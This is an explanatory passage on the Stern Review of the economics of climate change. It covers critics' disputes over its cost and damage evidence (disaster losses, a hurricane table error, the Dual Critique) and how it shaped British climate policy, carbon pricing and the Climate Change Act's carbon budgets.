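Tol and Yohe pointed out that Anderson's calculation ignored the effect of higher energy prices on economic growth and the cost of scrapping power stations before they wear out. The models in chapter 10 cover some of these effects, which is one reason the team used both methods. The Oxford economist Dieter Helm was less concerned about the models than about political leaders, who he thought had been too ready to accept the 1 percent figure when they had hardly begun to design the policies that would achieve it.

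Official reviewers were more favourable. In 2008 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called the central estimate "reasonable", according to the encyclopedia entry *Stern Review*. The IPCC's 2007 report had estimated a median cost of 1.3 percent of GDP in 2050 for stabilising between 535 and 590 ppm, with a range from slightly below zero to 4 percent.

In June 2008 Stern doubled his estimate of the cost of action to around 2 percent of GDP. He said that climate change was moving faster than he had thought, so the world should aim for less than 500 ppm. The estimate rose because the stricter target required additional, more expensive cuts, not because he had found that individual technologies were more expensive.

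### What has happened to costs since 2006

The costs of the technologies that mattered most have fallen faster than almost any economist expected. The International Renewable Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, published these world average costs for new projects in July 2025.

| | 2010 | 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power, per megawatt-hour | $417 | $43 | 90% |
| Onshore wind, per megawatt-hour | $113 | $34 | 70% |
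| Offshore wind, per megawatt-hour | $208 | $79 | 62% |
| Battery storage, per kilowatt-hour of capacity | $2,571 | $192 | 93% |

These prices give a rough estimate of the cost of avoiding a ton of CO2. Suppose a new coal plant produces power at $65 per megawatt-hour and emits 0.9 tons of CO2 for each megawatt-hour. In 2010, replacing it with solar power cost about $390 per ton avoided, and onshore wind cost about $53. By 2024 both costs were below zero. These estimates leave out the cost of the storage, backup and power lines that wind and solar require, which rises as their share of the grid's power grows.

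In a 2022 paper in the journal *Joule*, Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford University compared old forecasts of solar costs with what happened. Across 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020, the average predicted fall was 2.6 percent a year, and none exceeded 6 percent. Costs actually fell 15 percent a year. Critics who thought Stern's team was too hopeful about new technology were therefore wrong about solar power.

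Other parts of Anderson's mix have done badly. Nuclear plants in Europe and the United States have become more expensive. Carbon capture still handles only about 50 million tons of CO2 a year, while the world emits more than 37 billion tons from fossil fuels. Steel, cement and aviation have no cheap substitute comparable to solar panels.

Nobody can test Stern's 1 percent estimate directly, because the world did not follow the emissions path it assumed. Dietz and Stern wrote in 2008 that global emissions would have to peak within 10 to 20 years, but CO2 emissions from fossil fuels were still at record levels in 2024. Delay has made any given target more expensive to meet, while cheaper technology has pushed the cost down. In 2022 the IPCC estimated that pathways likely to keep warming below 2°C would reduce world GDP in 2050 by 1.3 to 2.7 percent, before counting any avoided damage. That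 estimate is close to the one Stern gave in 2008, and it is for a stricter target than 550 ppm.

### Britain's estimates for net zero

Britain has more detailed estimates than most countries because its official adviser, the Climate Change Committee, recalculates the cost for each new emissions target. In 2019 the committee estimated that net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as the country emits, would cost 1 to 2 percent of GDP in 2050. In its February 2025 advice on the Seventh Carbon Budget, the committee lowered the estimate to an average of 0.2 percent of GDP, or about £4 billion, a year until 2050.

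This small net cost is the difference between two large figures. The committee expects extra investment of about £26 billion a year, for example in wind farms, heat pumps and power lines, and savings of about £22 billion a year, mostly on fuel. If the savings were a fifth smaller, the net cost would double to more than £8 billion. That is still about 0.4 percent of GDP, but the result depends strongly on the future price of gas and on how cheaply companies can build.

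Recent offshore wind prices have been less encouraging than the committee's estimate. Net Zero Watch, which campaigns against the target, accuses the committee of assuming much cheaper wind power than developers actually offer. In the government auction of January 2026, offshore wind projects in England and Wales won contracts at about £91 per megawatt-hour. The winning price in 2022 was roughly £52 in the same year's prices, although the newer contracts also run longer. Higher interest rates and more expensive equipment explain much of the increase.

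The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent fiscal forecaster, estimated in July 2025 that the transition would cost the public finances about £30 billion a year until 2050. This is the cost to the government, while the committee's £4 billion is the cost to the whole economy, so the two figures don't conflict, although opponents of net zero quote the larger one as if they did. About two-thirds of the £30 billion is lost tax revenue, mainly fuel duty that drivers of electric cars no longer pay. The Treasury loses that money, but the drivers keep it, so the country as a whole is no poorer. The government still has to replace the revenue or borrow more, so a policy that costs the economy very little can be expensive for the people who pay the new taxes.

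## Disputes over the damage evidence

The Stern Review describes the harm from warming in two ways. The model runs in chapter 6 produced the loss of 5 to 20 percent, while chapters 3 to 5 cover water, food, health, land and extreme weather one at a time, mostly by summarising other people's research. Most of the factual complaints about the Review concern these descriptive chapters, and PAGE2002 did not use the disputed figures.

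That is only a partial defence. In their reply to critics, Dietz and colleagues called the modelling "supplementary" and wrote that the physical impacts, which the descriptive chapters cover, "form the core of our case for action". They also used those impacts to check the model, asking whether a loss above 5 percent fitted the list of likely damages, and concluded, "We feel that it does." An error in chapter 5 therefore weakens the evidence they considered most important, even though it can't change the 5 percent figure.

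### The forecast of disaster losses

The Stern Review states in chapter 5 and the summary that storms, floods, droughts and heatwaves could cost 0.5 to 1 percent of world GDP a year by the middle of the century. It relied on a 2006 paper by Robert Muir-Wood, of the consultancy Risk Management Solutions, and his colleagues. Muir-Wood's group had normalised the disaster losses of past decades, which means scaling them up for later growth in population and wealth. A flood that destroyed a hundred houses in 1970 might destroy three hundred today because people have built more houses. Any rise in losses that remains after this adjustment could come from worse weather.

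The Stern Review took a 2 percent annual rise in normalised losses since the 1970s and extended it to 2050. Its lower estimate keeps the rate at 2 percent, while its upper estimate raises the rate by one percentage point every decade, up to 6 percent. A starting loss of 0.2 percent of world GDP in 2005 reproduces both estimates.

| Year | Losses grow by 2% a year | Growth rate rises each decade |
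|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.20% of GDP | 0.20% of GDP |
| 2015 | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| 2025 | 0.30% | 0.33% |
| 2035 | 0.36% | 0.49% |
| 2050 | 0.49% | 1.06% |

In *Mistreatment of the economic impacts of extreme events in the Stern Review*, the political scientist Roger Pielke (2007) accused Stern's team of cherry-picking a single study and misrepresenting it. He had commissioned the study, by Muir-Wood's group, for a workshop. The group found no significant trend from 1950 to 2005. It found one only from 1970, when the records become more complete, and that shorter period ends with the very costly American hurricanes of 2004 and 2005. Stern's team reported only the shorter period. Muir-Wood's group also made no forecasts, so the increase from 2 to 6 percent, which more than doubles the loss in 2050, has no source.

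Muir-Wood agreed with the criticism. He accused Stern of "going far beyond what was an acceptable extrapolation of the evidence" in a newspaper report that Pielke (2010) reprinted. A spokesman for Stern replied that Muir-Wood "may have been deceived by his own observations". This reply does not explain the choice of period or the rising rate.

Pielke (2026), in *Bad Science, Big Consequences*, calculates that the Review predicted average losses of more than $500 billion for 2025. Actual losses that year were about $200 billion, or roughly 0.17 percent of world output. He probably overstates the gap. The growth rates in the table imply $350 to $380 billion for 2025, so his figure seems to start from a higher base. Losses also vary a lot from year to year. Munich Re, the insurer whose data he uses, counted about $320 billion of disaster losses in 2024, mostly from weather. But losses have not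 climbed steadily as a share of GDP, and Pielke is right that the forecast has so far been too high.

He had made a similar comparison in October 2016, when he wrote on Twitter that the Review had predicted losses above 0.6 percent of GDP for that year. Rabett (2016), in *The Credulous Bunny Takes a Look*, compared this claim with the Review's summary, which gave a range of 0.5 to 1 percent for the middle of the century.

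Pielke also claims that the team turned a trend of 1 percent into 2 percent. In the sentence he quotes, Muir-Wood's group call the trend since 1970 significant "at 1%". That looks like a significance level (chance alone would produce such a trend less than one time in a hundred) rather than a growth rate. The IPCC's 2007 report gives the trend in the same paper as 2 percent a year, so the team's starting rate has a source. Low losses also do not show that warming has no effect on disasters, because better warnings, flood defences and building codes reduce damage too, and normalising the losses does not correct for them.

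In *What a Tangled Web We Weave*, Pielke (2010) claimed that as much as 40 percent of the Review's estimate of global costs came from its misuse of Muir-Wood's paper. This is wrong for the modelled total of 5 to 20 percent. Dietz and colleagues deny that they added any separate damage for extreme weather, and Hope had calibrated PAGE2002 to evidence in the IPCC's 2001 report, which was published five years before Muir-Wood's paper was written. Removing the disaster forecast would cut a striking sentence from the Review's summary and part of chapter 5, but it would not change the modelled total.

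### A hurricane figure ten times too high

Chapter 5 also contained a plain mistake. In the text, the team cited an estimate by Nordhaus that 2 to 3°C of warming could double American hurricane losses, from 0.06 to 0.13 percent of US GDP. Nordhaus had found that damage rises with about the ninth power of wind speed, so winds only 9 percent stronger would double the losses. But a table eight pages later gave the losses as 0.6 and 1.3 percent. In an economy of about $13 trillion, the error raised the higher figure from $17 billion a year to $170 billion.

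In his 2007 paper, Pielke pointed out the discrepancy and suggested that it might be a typing error. In January 2010 he found that the copy on the government's website now had the right figures, with no note of the change, and he accused those responsible of deciding to "rewrite history". A reader then showed him a Treasury Q&A page where officials admitted the error and promised a list of corrections, but Pielke knew of no such list.

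PAGE2002 did not use the faulty figure. The model's average loss for the United States in 2100, from all causes, is 0.4 percent of GDP, less than a third of the table's figure for hurricanes alone. Almost none of that 0.4 percent is market damage, which includes wrecked buildings.

Pielke wrote that with the correct hurricane figure, the table's losses for the United States, Britain and Europe are far below the 1 percent of GDP that the disaster forecast implies for rich countries. The team had estimated the cost of extreme weather in two ways in the same chapter, and the results disagree.

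### Water, health and displaced people

Tol complained that Stern's team had chosen the most pessimistic study available on water, health and several other subjects. Nordhaus also remarked that the team favoured studies with high damages.

For water, the Stern Review used research by the hydrologist Nigel Arnell, who counted people living in river basins with less than 1,000 cubic metres of water per person a year. The Review estimated that 3°C of warming would cause water shortages for 1 to 4 billion more people. Tol objected that Arnell had left out the ways people in dry places adapt, such as building reservoirs, recycling water, switching crops and desalinating seawater.

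In *Response to The Stern Review*, Arnell, Warren and Nicholls (2007) answered a similar charge from other critics by explaining that the Review's indicators for food and coastal flooding allow for adaptation, while the others measure exposure. Arnell's figure therefore counts people who will live where water becomes scarcer, whether or not they go without. This explanation defends Arnell's research better than it defends the Review, which presented exposure as harm by using the word "suffer". The Review did report in the same table that up to 5 billion people would gain water, at some extra risk of floods.

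The Review used World Health Organization figures to estimate that 1°C of warming would lead to at least 300,000 deaths a year, mainly from diarrhoea, malaria and malnutrition. These are diseases of poverty, and earlier research by Tol and Hadi Dowlatabadi found that malaria deaths almost disappear once a country's income passes about $3,100 per person. The Review's own model assumes average incomes far above that by 2200, so malaria deaths should be rare by then even in a much hotter world. This objection is weaker for the next few decades. The world has already passed 1°C of warming, and malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa.

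The weakest source was a 1995 estimate by Norman Myers and Jennifer Kent that climate change could permanently displace 150 to 200 million people by 2050. They started from the number of people living in places that flooding and drought would threaten, and Myers later said that the figure required "heroic extrapolations". The Stern Review used the estimate but warned that nobody had tested it rigorously. The World Bank's 2021 report *Groundswell* projected that 44 to 216 million people might move within their own countries by 2050 because of the gradual effects of climate change. The old estimate is therefore not absurd as an upper limit, but most of these people would move to another district, often by choice, and would not be refugees in the usual sense.

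PAGE2002 used none of these estimates. It has no separate terms for water shortages or malaria, and it leaves out migration. Dietz and colleagues denied that they had systematically chosen assumptions that gave high damages, and their comparison of PAGE2002 with other models supports them. But that comparison does not address Tol's complaint, which was mostly about how the team chose sources for the descriptive chapters.

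### The "Dual Critique"

*The Stern Review: A Dual Critique* (Carter, Byatt and colleagues, 2006), a pair of papers in the journal *World Economics*, was the broadest attack. The first paper challenged the climate science and had five authors, including the geologist Robert Carter and the atmospheric physicist Richard Lindzen. The second challenged the economics and had ten, including Ian Byatt, a former regulator of England's water companies; David Henderson, a former chief economist of the OECD; and Nigel Lawson, formerly Margaret Thatcher's finance minister.

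Carter, de Freitas and colleagues (2007), in *Climate Science and the Stern Review*, claimed that nobody had yet found a distinct human signal in the climate record. Carter's group also wrote that the evidence for dangerous climate change was "far from overwhelming". They argued that late twentieth-century warming was no faster than the warming between 1905 and 1940, which they considered natural. Weather balloons and satellites showed a rise of 0.1 to 0.2°C per decade, while the Review emphasised future rates of 0.3 to 0.6°C. They also mentioned Stern's admission, in a January 2006 lecture, that six months earlier he "wasn't really sure" what the greenhouse effect was.

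Unlike the complaints about hurricanes or water, this challenge directly affects the headline figure, because every run of PAGE2002 starts with emissions that warm the planet. If greenhouse gases had little effect, the modelled loss would shrink towards zero. But the challenge has the least evidence behind it. In 2007 the IPCC put the probability that human activity had caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century at over 90 percent, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Climate scientists estimate that human activity warmed the world at about 0.27°C per decade between 2015 and 2024, just below the range that Carter's group considered implausible.

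Other scientists replied at the time. Simmonds and Steffen (2007), in *Response to 'The Stern Review'*, accused Carter's group of using evidence selectively, as the group had accused Stern of doing. Glikson (2007), in *A Response to The Stern Review*, questioned the group's understanding of the science and objected to the word "alarmist". In *Right for the right reasons*, four members of Stern's team and Dennis Anderson called the group's position partisan and "increasingly untenable".

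Carter's group made a better point about tone, complaining that the Review too often stated what "will" happen despite its own warning that modelling over such long periods requires "caution and humility". They also quoted the IPCC's view that scientists cannot predict a particular future climate and can at most estimate the probabilities of different ones. The Review tried to estimate such probabilities with the PAGE2002 model, but its summary emphasised the averages much more than the ranges.

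In the economics paper, Byatt and colleagues called the Review "deeply flawed". Their objections included the special discount rate for climate policy and the costs of drastic emission cuts, some of which would fall on the world's poor. Lawson and some of his co-authors also doubted the science, but these objections do not depend on that doubt. Economists who accepted the IPCC's findings made similar complaints about discounting.

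Byatt's group wrongly suggested that Stern's team had "ramped up" the damage total by adding extreme weather, political instability and knock-on effects. Dietz and colleagues replied that they had added none of these. They also rejected the charge that they had neglected adaptation, which takes up three chapters of the Review.

An annex covered the IPCC's economic scenarios. Henderson and the Australian statistician Ian Castles had argued for several years that the IPCC should not compare national incomes at market exchange rates, which make poor countries look poorer than they are. This criticism concerns the inputs to PAGE2002, but Stern's team had already switched to purchasing power parity, which compares incomes by what they can buy. The switch gave poor countries a larger share of world output. Because those countries suffer most of the damage in the model, the switch probably raised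 the estimated loss.

### Damage that the model left out

Other critics thought Stern's figures were too low. Ackerman wrote that, if anything, the Review understated the urgency of the problem, and he found its descriptions of a transformed world more powerful than its numbers. Baer (2007), in *The worth of an ice-sheet*, criticised the treatment of catastrophic impacts in PAGE2002, which caps the loss from a catastrophe at 20 percent of a region's GDP, even if a melting ice sheet eventually floods many of the world's largest cities.

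Eric Neumayer, of the London School of Economics, called the Review a missed opportunity. It converted damage to ecosystems into an equivalent loss of consumption, which implies that enough extra income can make up for any loss of nature. Neumayer thought this gave up the best argument for early action. If people in 2200 cannot replace a coral reef or a stable climate at any price, their wealth is poor compensation, and the dispute over discount rates matters much less.

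Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson expressed a similar idea mathematically in *An Even Sterner Review* (2008). As people acquire more goods while nature stays the same or declines, nature becomes relatively scarce and its value rises. In their framework the value rises each year by

(g − n) ÷ σ

where g is the growth of consumption, n is the growth of nature's services, and σ measures how easily goods can replace them. Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year, nature does not grow, and σ is 0.5, which means that goods are a poor substitute. The value of nature then rises by 4 percent a year. An economist who discounts money at 5 percent should discount a given loss of nature at only about 1 percent, which is lower than Stern's 1.4 percent. When Sterner and Persson put rising prices into a version of DICE, deep early cuts became the best policy even with discounting like Nordhaus's.

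Their result depends heavily on σ, and economists have little evidence about its value. If σ is 2, nature's value rises by only 1 percent a year and the effective discount rate is 4 percent. How well other goods can substitute for nature also varies from case to case. Air conditioning is a fairly good substitute for cool summers for those who can afford it, but an extinct species has no substitute.

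Dietz and colleagues accepted that the calculation should include rising relative prices, which they roughly estimated would add 2 percentage points to the loss. They expected conflict and migration to add more than a little, but gave no figure. The model also leaves out a dislike of irreversible decisions. Unlike the disaster forecast and the hurricane table, these omissions affect the modelled loss directly, so including them would raise the headline estimate. How far it would rise is unclear, because falling vulnerability in a richer world would lower it.

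### Publication without peer review

The Treasury published the Review as a government report, without sending it to independent referees as a journal would have done. Nordhaus considered this a serious weakness and read the Review partly as a work of advocacy. The team had commissioned papers from outside experts and talked to many scientists who were drafting the IPCC's next report. Unlike referees, however, these advisers could not hold up publication until the team answered their objections.

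A referee might well have caught the hurricane error, since the chapter's text and table contradicted each other. Anyone who knew the research on disasters would have asked where the rising growth rate came from. Referees would probably also have demanded tests of different values for δ, η and the damage exponent before publication. Stern's team added those tests in a postscript, after newspapers around the world had reported the 5 to 20 percent estimate. Peer review would not have settled the ethical dispute over discounting, and it could not have supplied evidence about damage at 7°C of warming.

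Peer review also fails fairly often. The IPCC's 2007 report went through several rounds of expert review, yet it cited the same workshop paper by Muir-Wood's group. In a passage that the blog Hot Topic reprinted, the report stated that after normalisation "there still remains an underlying rising trend". *Nature* peer-reviewed the 2024 paper on income losses that it later retracted. Carter's group made this argument against climate science in general, calling peer review "too inbred" and asking for independent audits of any study that governments use to justify trillion-dollar policies.

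Dietz and colleagues said that Hope would re-run PAGE2002 on request and that Anderson's cost calculations were available online. This was more access than many economists offered at the time, but critics who wanted to test the damage figures still had to ask the team for help.

The missing procedure did its clearest harm after publication. Journals print a dated correction so that readers can see what changed and judge whether it matters. Nobody marked the correction to the Review's hurricane table, so Pielke could accuse the government of a cover-up more than three years later, although the corrected number had never entered the model. Tol and Yohe (2006) had warned that the Review's errors would let opponents of climate policy distract from the case for early action.

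## How the Review influenced British climate policy

The Review had authority in Whitehall because it was a Treasury report by the head of the Government Economic Service, so ministers could not dismiss it as the work of environmentalists.

### From a Lords committee to the Climate Change Act

Some of the first people to ask for a Treasury study were sceptics. On 6 July 2005, the day the G8 summit opened at Gleneagles, the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee published a report, *The Economics of Climate Change*. The committee, which included Nigel Lawson, thought the government had neglected the costs and benefits of its climate policy and urged the Treasury to examine them. Brown announced Stern's review less than two weeks later. The timing suggests a link, although Blair had already made climate change a theme of Britain's year as chair of the G8.

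Lawson later complained to the Commons Treasury Committee that Stern was asking people to make sacrifices for much richer descendants (quoted in Webb, 2008, *The Stern Review and the discount rate*, a briefing for MPs).

Blair and Brown launched the Review with Stern at the Royal Society. Blair called it the most important report on the future that his government had published, and Brown announced that Al Gore, the former US vice-president, would advise him on the environment. Two weeks later, the government included a climate bill in its programme. The draft of March 2007 set a target of cutting CO2 emissions by 60 percent from their 1990 level by 2050. The Climate Change Act, which became law on 26 November 2008, raised the target to 80 percent and extended it to all the main greenhouse gases. *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan, 2018) reports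 that only three MPs voted against the bill at its second and third readings.

The Act turns the 2050 target into a series of five-year carbon budgets, each of which limits the country's total emissions. The five-year period allows for a cold winter or the temporary closure of a power station. Parliament sets each budget about twelve years ahead, which gives investors notice and makes MPs less anxious about the immediate effect on their constituents.

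An independent Committee on Climate Change recommends the carbon budgets and reports on progress every year. Like a central bank's interest-rate committee, it has experts who can take a longer view than politicians, but it can only advise. Ministers who reject its advice have to explain why. The Climate Change Act imposes no penalty for missing a budget and relies on embarrassment in Parliament and the threat of a court case.

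### The decision to legislate

Political scientists began debating the Review's effect almost at once. Jordan and Lorenzoni (2007), in *Is there now a political climate for policy change?*, asked whether it was a turning point or another missed opportunity. The most detailed answer is in Carter and Jacobs's *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, which draws on government documents and interviews with ministers, advisers, officials and campaigners. Neil Carter is a political scientist at the University of York, not the geologist who attacked Stern's science. Michael Jacobs was Brown's special adviser on climate change from 2004 to 2010, so he had taken part in the events he was describing.

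The Review is hard to credit with the decision to legislate, because political support for a climate law had grown before it was published in October 2006. In May 2005, the environmental group Friends of the Earth started a campaign called the Big Ask, whose one demand was a law setting binding targets for annual emission cuts. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader that December, was using the environment to improve his party's image. He backed the campaign on 1 September 2006, and by the end of the month 412 MPs, well over half the Commons, had signed a motion calling for a bill.

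David Miliband, the environment secretary, announced a bill within six weeks of Cameron's endorsement. On 26 October, four days before the Review was published, The Guardian quoted him as saying in private, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea." Ministers probably knew roughly what Stern would conclude, but the reason Miliband gave was the other parties' support for the idea.

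An earlier dispute had followed a similar course. In the spring of 2006, the government had to set a limit on industrial emissions under the European Union's emissions trading system, in which firms buy and sell permits to emit. Officials proposed a cut of between 4.1 and 8 million tons of carbon below business as usual, and the Treasury and the trade department insisted on the low end. Cameron publicly challenged the government to choose the high end. Miliband persuaded Brown, who agreed to 8 million tons four months before Stern reported.

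All of Carter and Jacobs's interviewees called Cameron's influence critical. It worked partly by letting ministers propose strict climate policies without fearing an attack from the opposition. Between 2007 and 2010, only 5 to 10 percent of people named the environment as one of the main issues facing Britain, so the parties were not competing for a large bloc of green voters. Carter and Jacobs think the parties were responding to campaigners and protecting the images they had built.

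These causes were also connected, because the government was creating some of the pressure on itself, and the Review was part of that effort. In December 2005, five months after commissioning the Review, Brown invited the leaders of environmental groups to Downing Street and encouraged them to organise a mass campaign that would justify stronger policy. Blair encouraged a group of company directors to write him a public letter demanding tougher targets.

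Fankhauser and colleagues interviewed 33 politicians, officials and business representatives ten years after the Act. Those who had worked on the Act remembered the Review and the Gleneagles summit as milestones. The researchers listed five conditions that made the Act possible: domestic momentum since Gleneagles, similar laws in other countries, a supportive opposition, Miliband's ambition and active campaigners. They did not list the Review, which is notable because all three worked at the institute that Stern chairs. Their account of the campaign isn't fully reliable, since it credits the Conservatives with starting the parliamentary motion, which Carter and Jacobs attribute to Friends of the Earth.

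Friends of the Earth alone could not have forced the government to act. Carter and Childs, who interviewed the campaign team for a study of the Big Ask, regard environmental groups as fairly weak political actors. The group succeeded because it had a simple proposal ready when the parties began to compete.

### An economic case from the Treasury

The Review had a clearer effect on how people in government and business argued about climate policy. Before 2006, the environment department was formally responsible for climate change, but the Treasury and the trade department controlled the important decisions. Both preferred to put a price on carbon through the European trading system and otherwise intervene as little as possible. An environment minister who wanted the government to do more was asking for money to protect nature, and the Treasury could reply that the economy came first.

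Stern undermined that answer by describing climate change as a threat to the economy. He was well placed to make this argument, and he wrote in the Treasury's everyday terms, such as externalities, percentages of GDP, and costs and benefits. A senior civil servant told Carter and Jacobs that the Review was "really very important in building the economic case" for acting at once. Companies and politicians of all parties began talking about a "low carbon economy". In 2007 the Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' group, published a report supporting stronger climate targets.

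Lorenzoni and Benson (2014), in *Radical institutional change in environmental governance*, also examined the arguments behind the Act. According to Gillard (2016), they found that the promise of commercial opportunities won over business, the chance to correct earlier failures won over policymakers, and moral urgency won over civil society. Gillard calls Stern's economic case "pivotal" but cites Carter and Jacobs for this, so it is not independent evidence. If Lorenzoni and Benson are right, the Review's comparison of costs and losses was one argument among several, and it probably mattered most to people who already worried about costs.

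The Treasury lost influence after it published the Review. Miliband had set up an Office of Climate Change in September 2006, with staff from all the main departments, and he assigned it to prepare the bill. In March 2007 European leaders agreed targets that required Britain to get 15 percent of its energy from renewable sources by 2020, up from about 2 percent. Treasury officials opposed that target. In October 2008 Brown, by then prime minister, moved energy and climate policy into a new department under Miliband's brother Ed. Ministers accepted the first carbon budgets despite the Treasury's misgivings.

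The government's plans for cutting emissions became much more ambitious between 2006 and 2009. Its programme of March 2006 contained new measures to cut emissions by an average of 2 to 3 million tons a year, and the plan of July 2009 aimed for cuts of more than 9 million tons a year. One adviser said that departments had earlier asked "how little can we get away with", but that by 2009 each wanted to do as much as it could.

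The Review deserves part of the credit for that change, but the European targets and the Act required new policies whether or not it had persuaded officials. After the 2008 financial crisis, ministers also defended climate spending as a way to create jobs, and they put £405 million into a low-carbon industrial strategy for reasons that had little to do with Stern's estimate of damage in 2200.

### Why the target rose to 80 percent

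The original 60 percent target predated the Review. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, had proposed it in 2000 as Britain's share of a worldwide effort to keep CO2 below 550 ppm, and the government adopted it in 2003. The Review argued that rich countries should cut emissions by 60 to 80 percent by 2050, which was compatible with both the old target and the new one.

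The Committee on Climate Change, which began work in February 2008 while Parliament was still debating the bill, recommended a target of 80 percent that October. *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009), published by the Department of Energy and Climate Change, describes the committee's reasoning. The committee first decided how much risk was acceptable, rather than comparing damage with costs. It concluded that the central estimate of warming in 2100 should stay as close as possible to 2°C and that the chance of reaching 4°C should be below 1 percent, because warming beyond 4°C could be catastrophic in ways that nobody knew how to value.

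The committee then looked for emission paths that met both conditions. If world emissions peaked in 2016 and then fell by 3 to 4 percent a year, the chance of staying below 2°C in 2100 was between 37 and 44 percent. If they peaked in 2028 and fell by 3 percent a year, the chance was only 17 percent.

Finally, the committee worked out Britain's share by assuming equal emissions per person. This was an ethical choice, and a different rule would have given a different target. World emissions had to fall to between 20 and 24 billion tons by 2050, or a little over 2 tons each for about 9 billion people. For a British population of roughly 75 million, that came to about 160 million tons, one-fifth of what the country emitted in 1990.

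The committee considered costs last, to test whether the country could afford the target. It estimated them at 1 to 2 percent of GDP in 2050 and judged that acceptable. This procedure resembles Stern's informal warning about extreme warming more than it resembles his model. But the committee's evidence about temperatures came from climate scientists, and its limit was stricter than the upper end of Stern's range, 550 ppm. The department cites estimates that stabilising at that level would give an 82 percent chance of eventually passing 2°C.

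### A carbon price based on Stern's damage estimate

British officials did use the Review's damage estimate directly in one place, the appraisal of individual projects. When a department compares two road schemes or two hospital designs, it needs a money value for the greenhouse gases each would emit. *The Social Costs of Carbon (SCC) Review*, from the environment department, Defra, records that government economists had recommended £70 per ton of carbon (about £19 per ton of CO2) in 2002, within a range of £35 to £140 per ton of carbon.

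In *The Social Cost Of Carbon And The Shadow Price Of Carbon*, the Defra economists Price, Thornton and Nelson (2007) replaced this value with a "shadow price" taken from the Review. They chose Stern's figure of $30 of damage per ton, for a path to 550 ppm, over his $85 for business as usual. Britain produced only 2 percent of the world's emissions, so the path depended on other countries, and they thought it most reasonable to assume that those countries would act. Using $85 would have meant assuming that no other country would, and would have led Britain to do more than its share.

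Price and colleagues converted $30 to £19, so despite the argument over Stern's damage figures, the official value started almost exactly where it had been in 2002. They raised it by 2 percent a year, because a ton emitted later does more damage, and adjusted it for inflation, which brought it to about £25 for 2007. If they had used $85, the starting value would have been £53.

Because the price depended on this assumption about other countries, departments would have undervalued emission cuts if the world failed to reduce emissions, which was the future Stern warned about. Each ton would then have done nearly three times as much damage as the price implied.

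Stern's discounting also affected project appraisal only through this price. Price and colleagues argued that his method suited deciding how much to pay to avoid dangerous climate change, because climate change affects the growth of the whole economy. A single road or school makes almost no difference to growth, so they kept the Treasury's standard rate of 3.5 percent for projects. If a project prevents one ton of emissions in 2037, the shadow price for that year is £46, which has a present value of about £16 when discounted over thirty years at 3.5 percent. A ton saved in 2037 therefore counted for about two-thirds as much as a ton saved in 2007.

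They also told departments to test values from only 10 percent below the price to 20 percent above it, partly because the old, wider range had hindered decisions. Stern's team had not reduced the uncertainty about the damage enough to justify such a narrow range.

The shadow price lasted nineteen months. In July 2009 the new energy and climate department replaced it with target-consistent values, which are based on the cost of meeting an emissions target. Officials gave two main reasons. First, published estimates of the damage ranged from zero to more than £1,000 per ton of carbon, and the models could not properly represent tipping points or effects such as mass migration. Second, Britain now had legal targets, and a price based on damage might be too low to meet them, in which case departments would keep approving projects that broke the carbon budgets.

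Most of the outside economists who reviewed the proposal strongly supported it and none opposed it, according to the UK government (2009). One of them, Johnson (2009), wrote that once a target exists, the consistent approach is to value carbon so that the country meets it. He also noted that the paper contained little about the shadow price, which was then only about fifteen months old.

The table compares the two methods. The first column shows the 2007 price rising by 2 percent a year, in 2007 prices, and the other columns show the 2009 values.

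| Year of emission | Shadow price based on Stern | Target-consistent, outside the European trading system | Target-consistent, inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £33 | £60 | £25 |
| 2030 | £40 | £70 | £70 |
| 2050 | £60 | £200 | £200 |

The values for 2020 differ because a British power station that emits less can sell its spare permits to another firm in the trading system, so the cut is worth only the price of a permit. Officials expected a worldwide carbon market to remove the difference by 2030.

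Officials can use a target-consistent value to find out whether insulating lofts is a cheaper way to meet the target than buying electric buses, but not whether the target itself is worth meeting, because a stricter target automatically raises the value of every ton saved. The change therefore removed a possible check on the targets, though a weak one, since the damage estimates ranged from nothing to more than £270 per ton of CO2 and could have justified almost any target. The department still wanted damage estimates to inform future targets, along with political judgment and international negotiations.

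The 2009 method is still in use. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives a central value of £273 per ton for 2025, rising to £398 in 2050, in 2022 prices. Stern's shadow price would have reached only about £50 by now in the same prices.

### The Act since 2008

The Act was most useful to its supporters when ministers lost interest in climate policy. Agreement between the parties weakened after 2010, as some Conservative MPs and newspapers attacked climate policy. Opponents of the fourth carbon budget won a promise that the government would review it, but the review left the budget unchanged. In 2012 Owen Paterson, who doubted that climate change was serious, became environment secretary. His reluctance made extra work for his officials, but the Act required a national plan for adapting to climate change, and they published one in 2013.

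Researchers have generally judged the Act a success. The Institute for Government's *Making Policy Stick* (2016) includes it among four examples of policies that lasted. Most of the experts interviewed for *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) thought the Act had made policy better informed and more forward-looking, but they disagreed about how well it protected against backsliding. Courts have provided some of that protection. In cases brought by Friends of the Earth and other groups, the High Court ruled the government's plans for meeting the carbon budgets unlawful in 2022 and again in 2024.

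In June 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the 2050 target from 80 percent to net zero, and the Commons approved the change without a vote. The Committee on Climate Change had recommended it the month before to meet Britain's obligations under the Paris Agreement of 2015. As in 2008, the committee started from a limit on warming and then checked the cost. It expected net zero to cost about the same share of GDP that Parliament had already accepted for the weaker target. The strongest objection inside the government came from the Treasury. Philip Hammond, the finance minister, warned May that net zero would cost more than £1 trillion. Two years later, under a different minister, the Treasury's review of net zero concluded, as Stern had, that global inaction would cost much more than action.

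The carbon budgets have become much stricter over time.

| Carbon budget | Years | Cut from 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2008–2012 | 25% |
| Second | 2013–2017 | 31% |
| Third | 2018–2022 | 37% |
| Fourth | 2023–2027 | 51% |
| Fifth | 2028–2032 | 57% |
| Sixth | 2033–2037 | 78% by 2035 |
| Seventh (committee's advice) | 2038–2042 | 87% by 2040 |

The sixth and seventh budgets also include Britain's share of emissions from international flights and shipping, which the earlier ones left out. The Act set a deadline of 30 June 2026 for putting the seventh into law.

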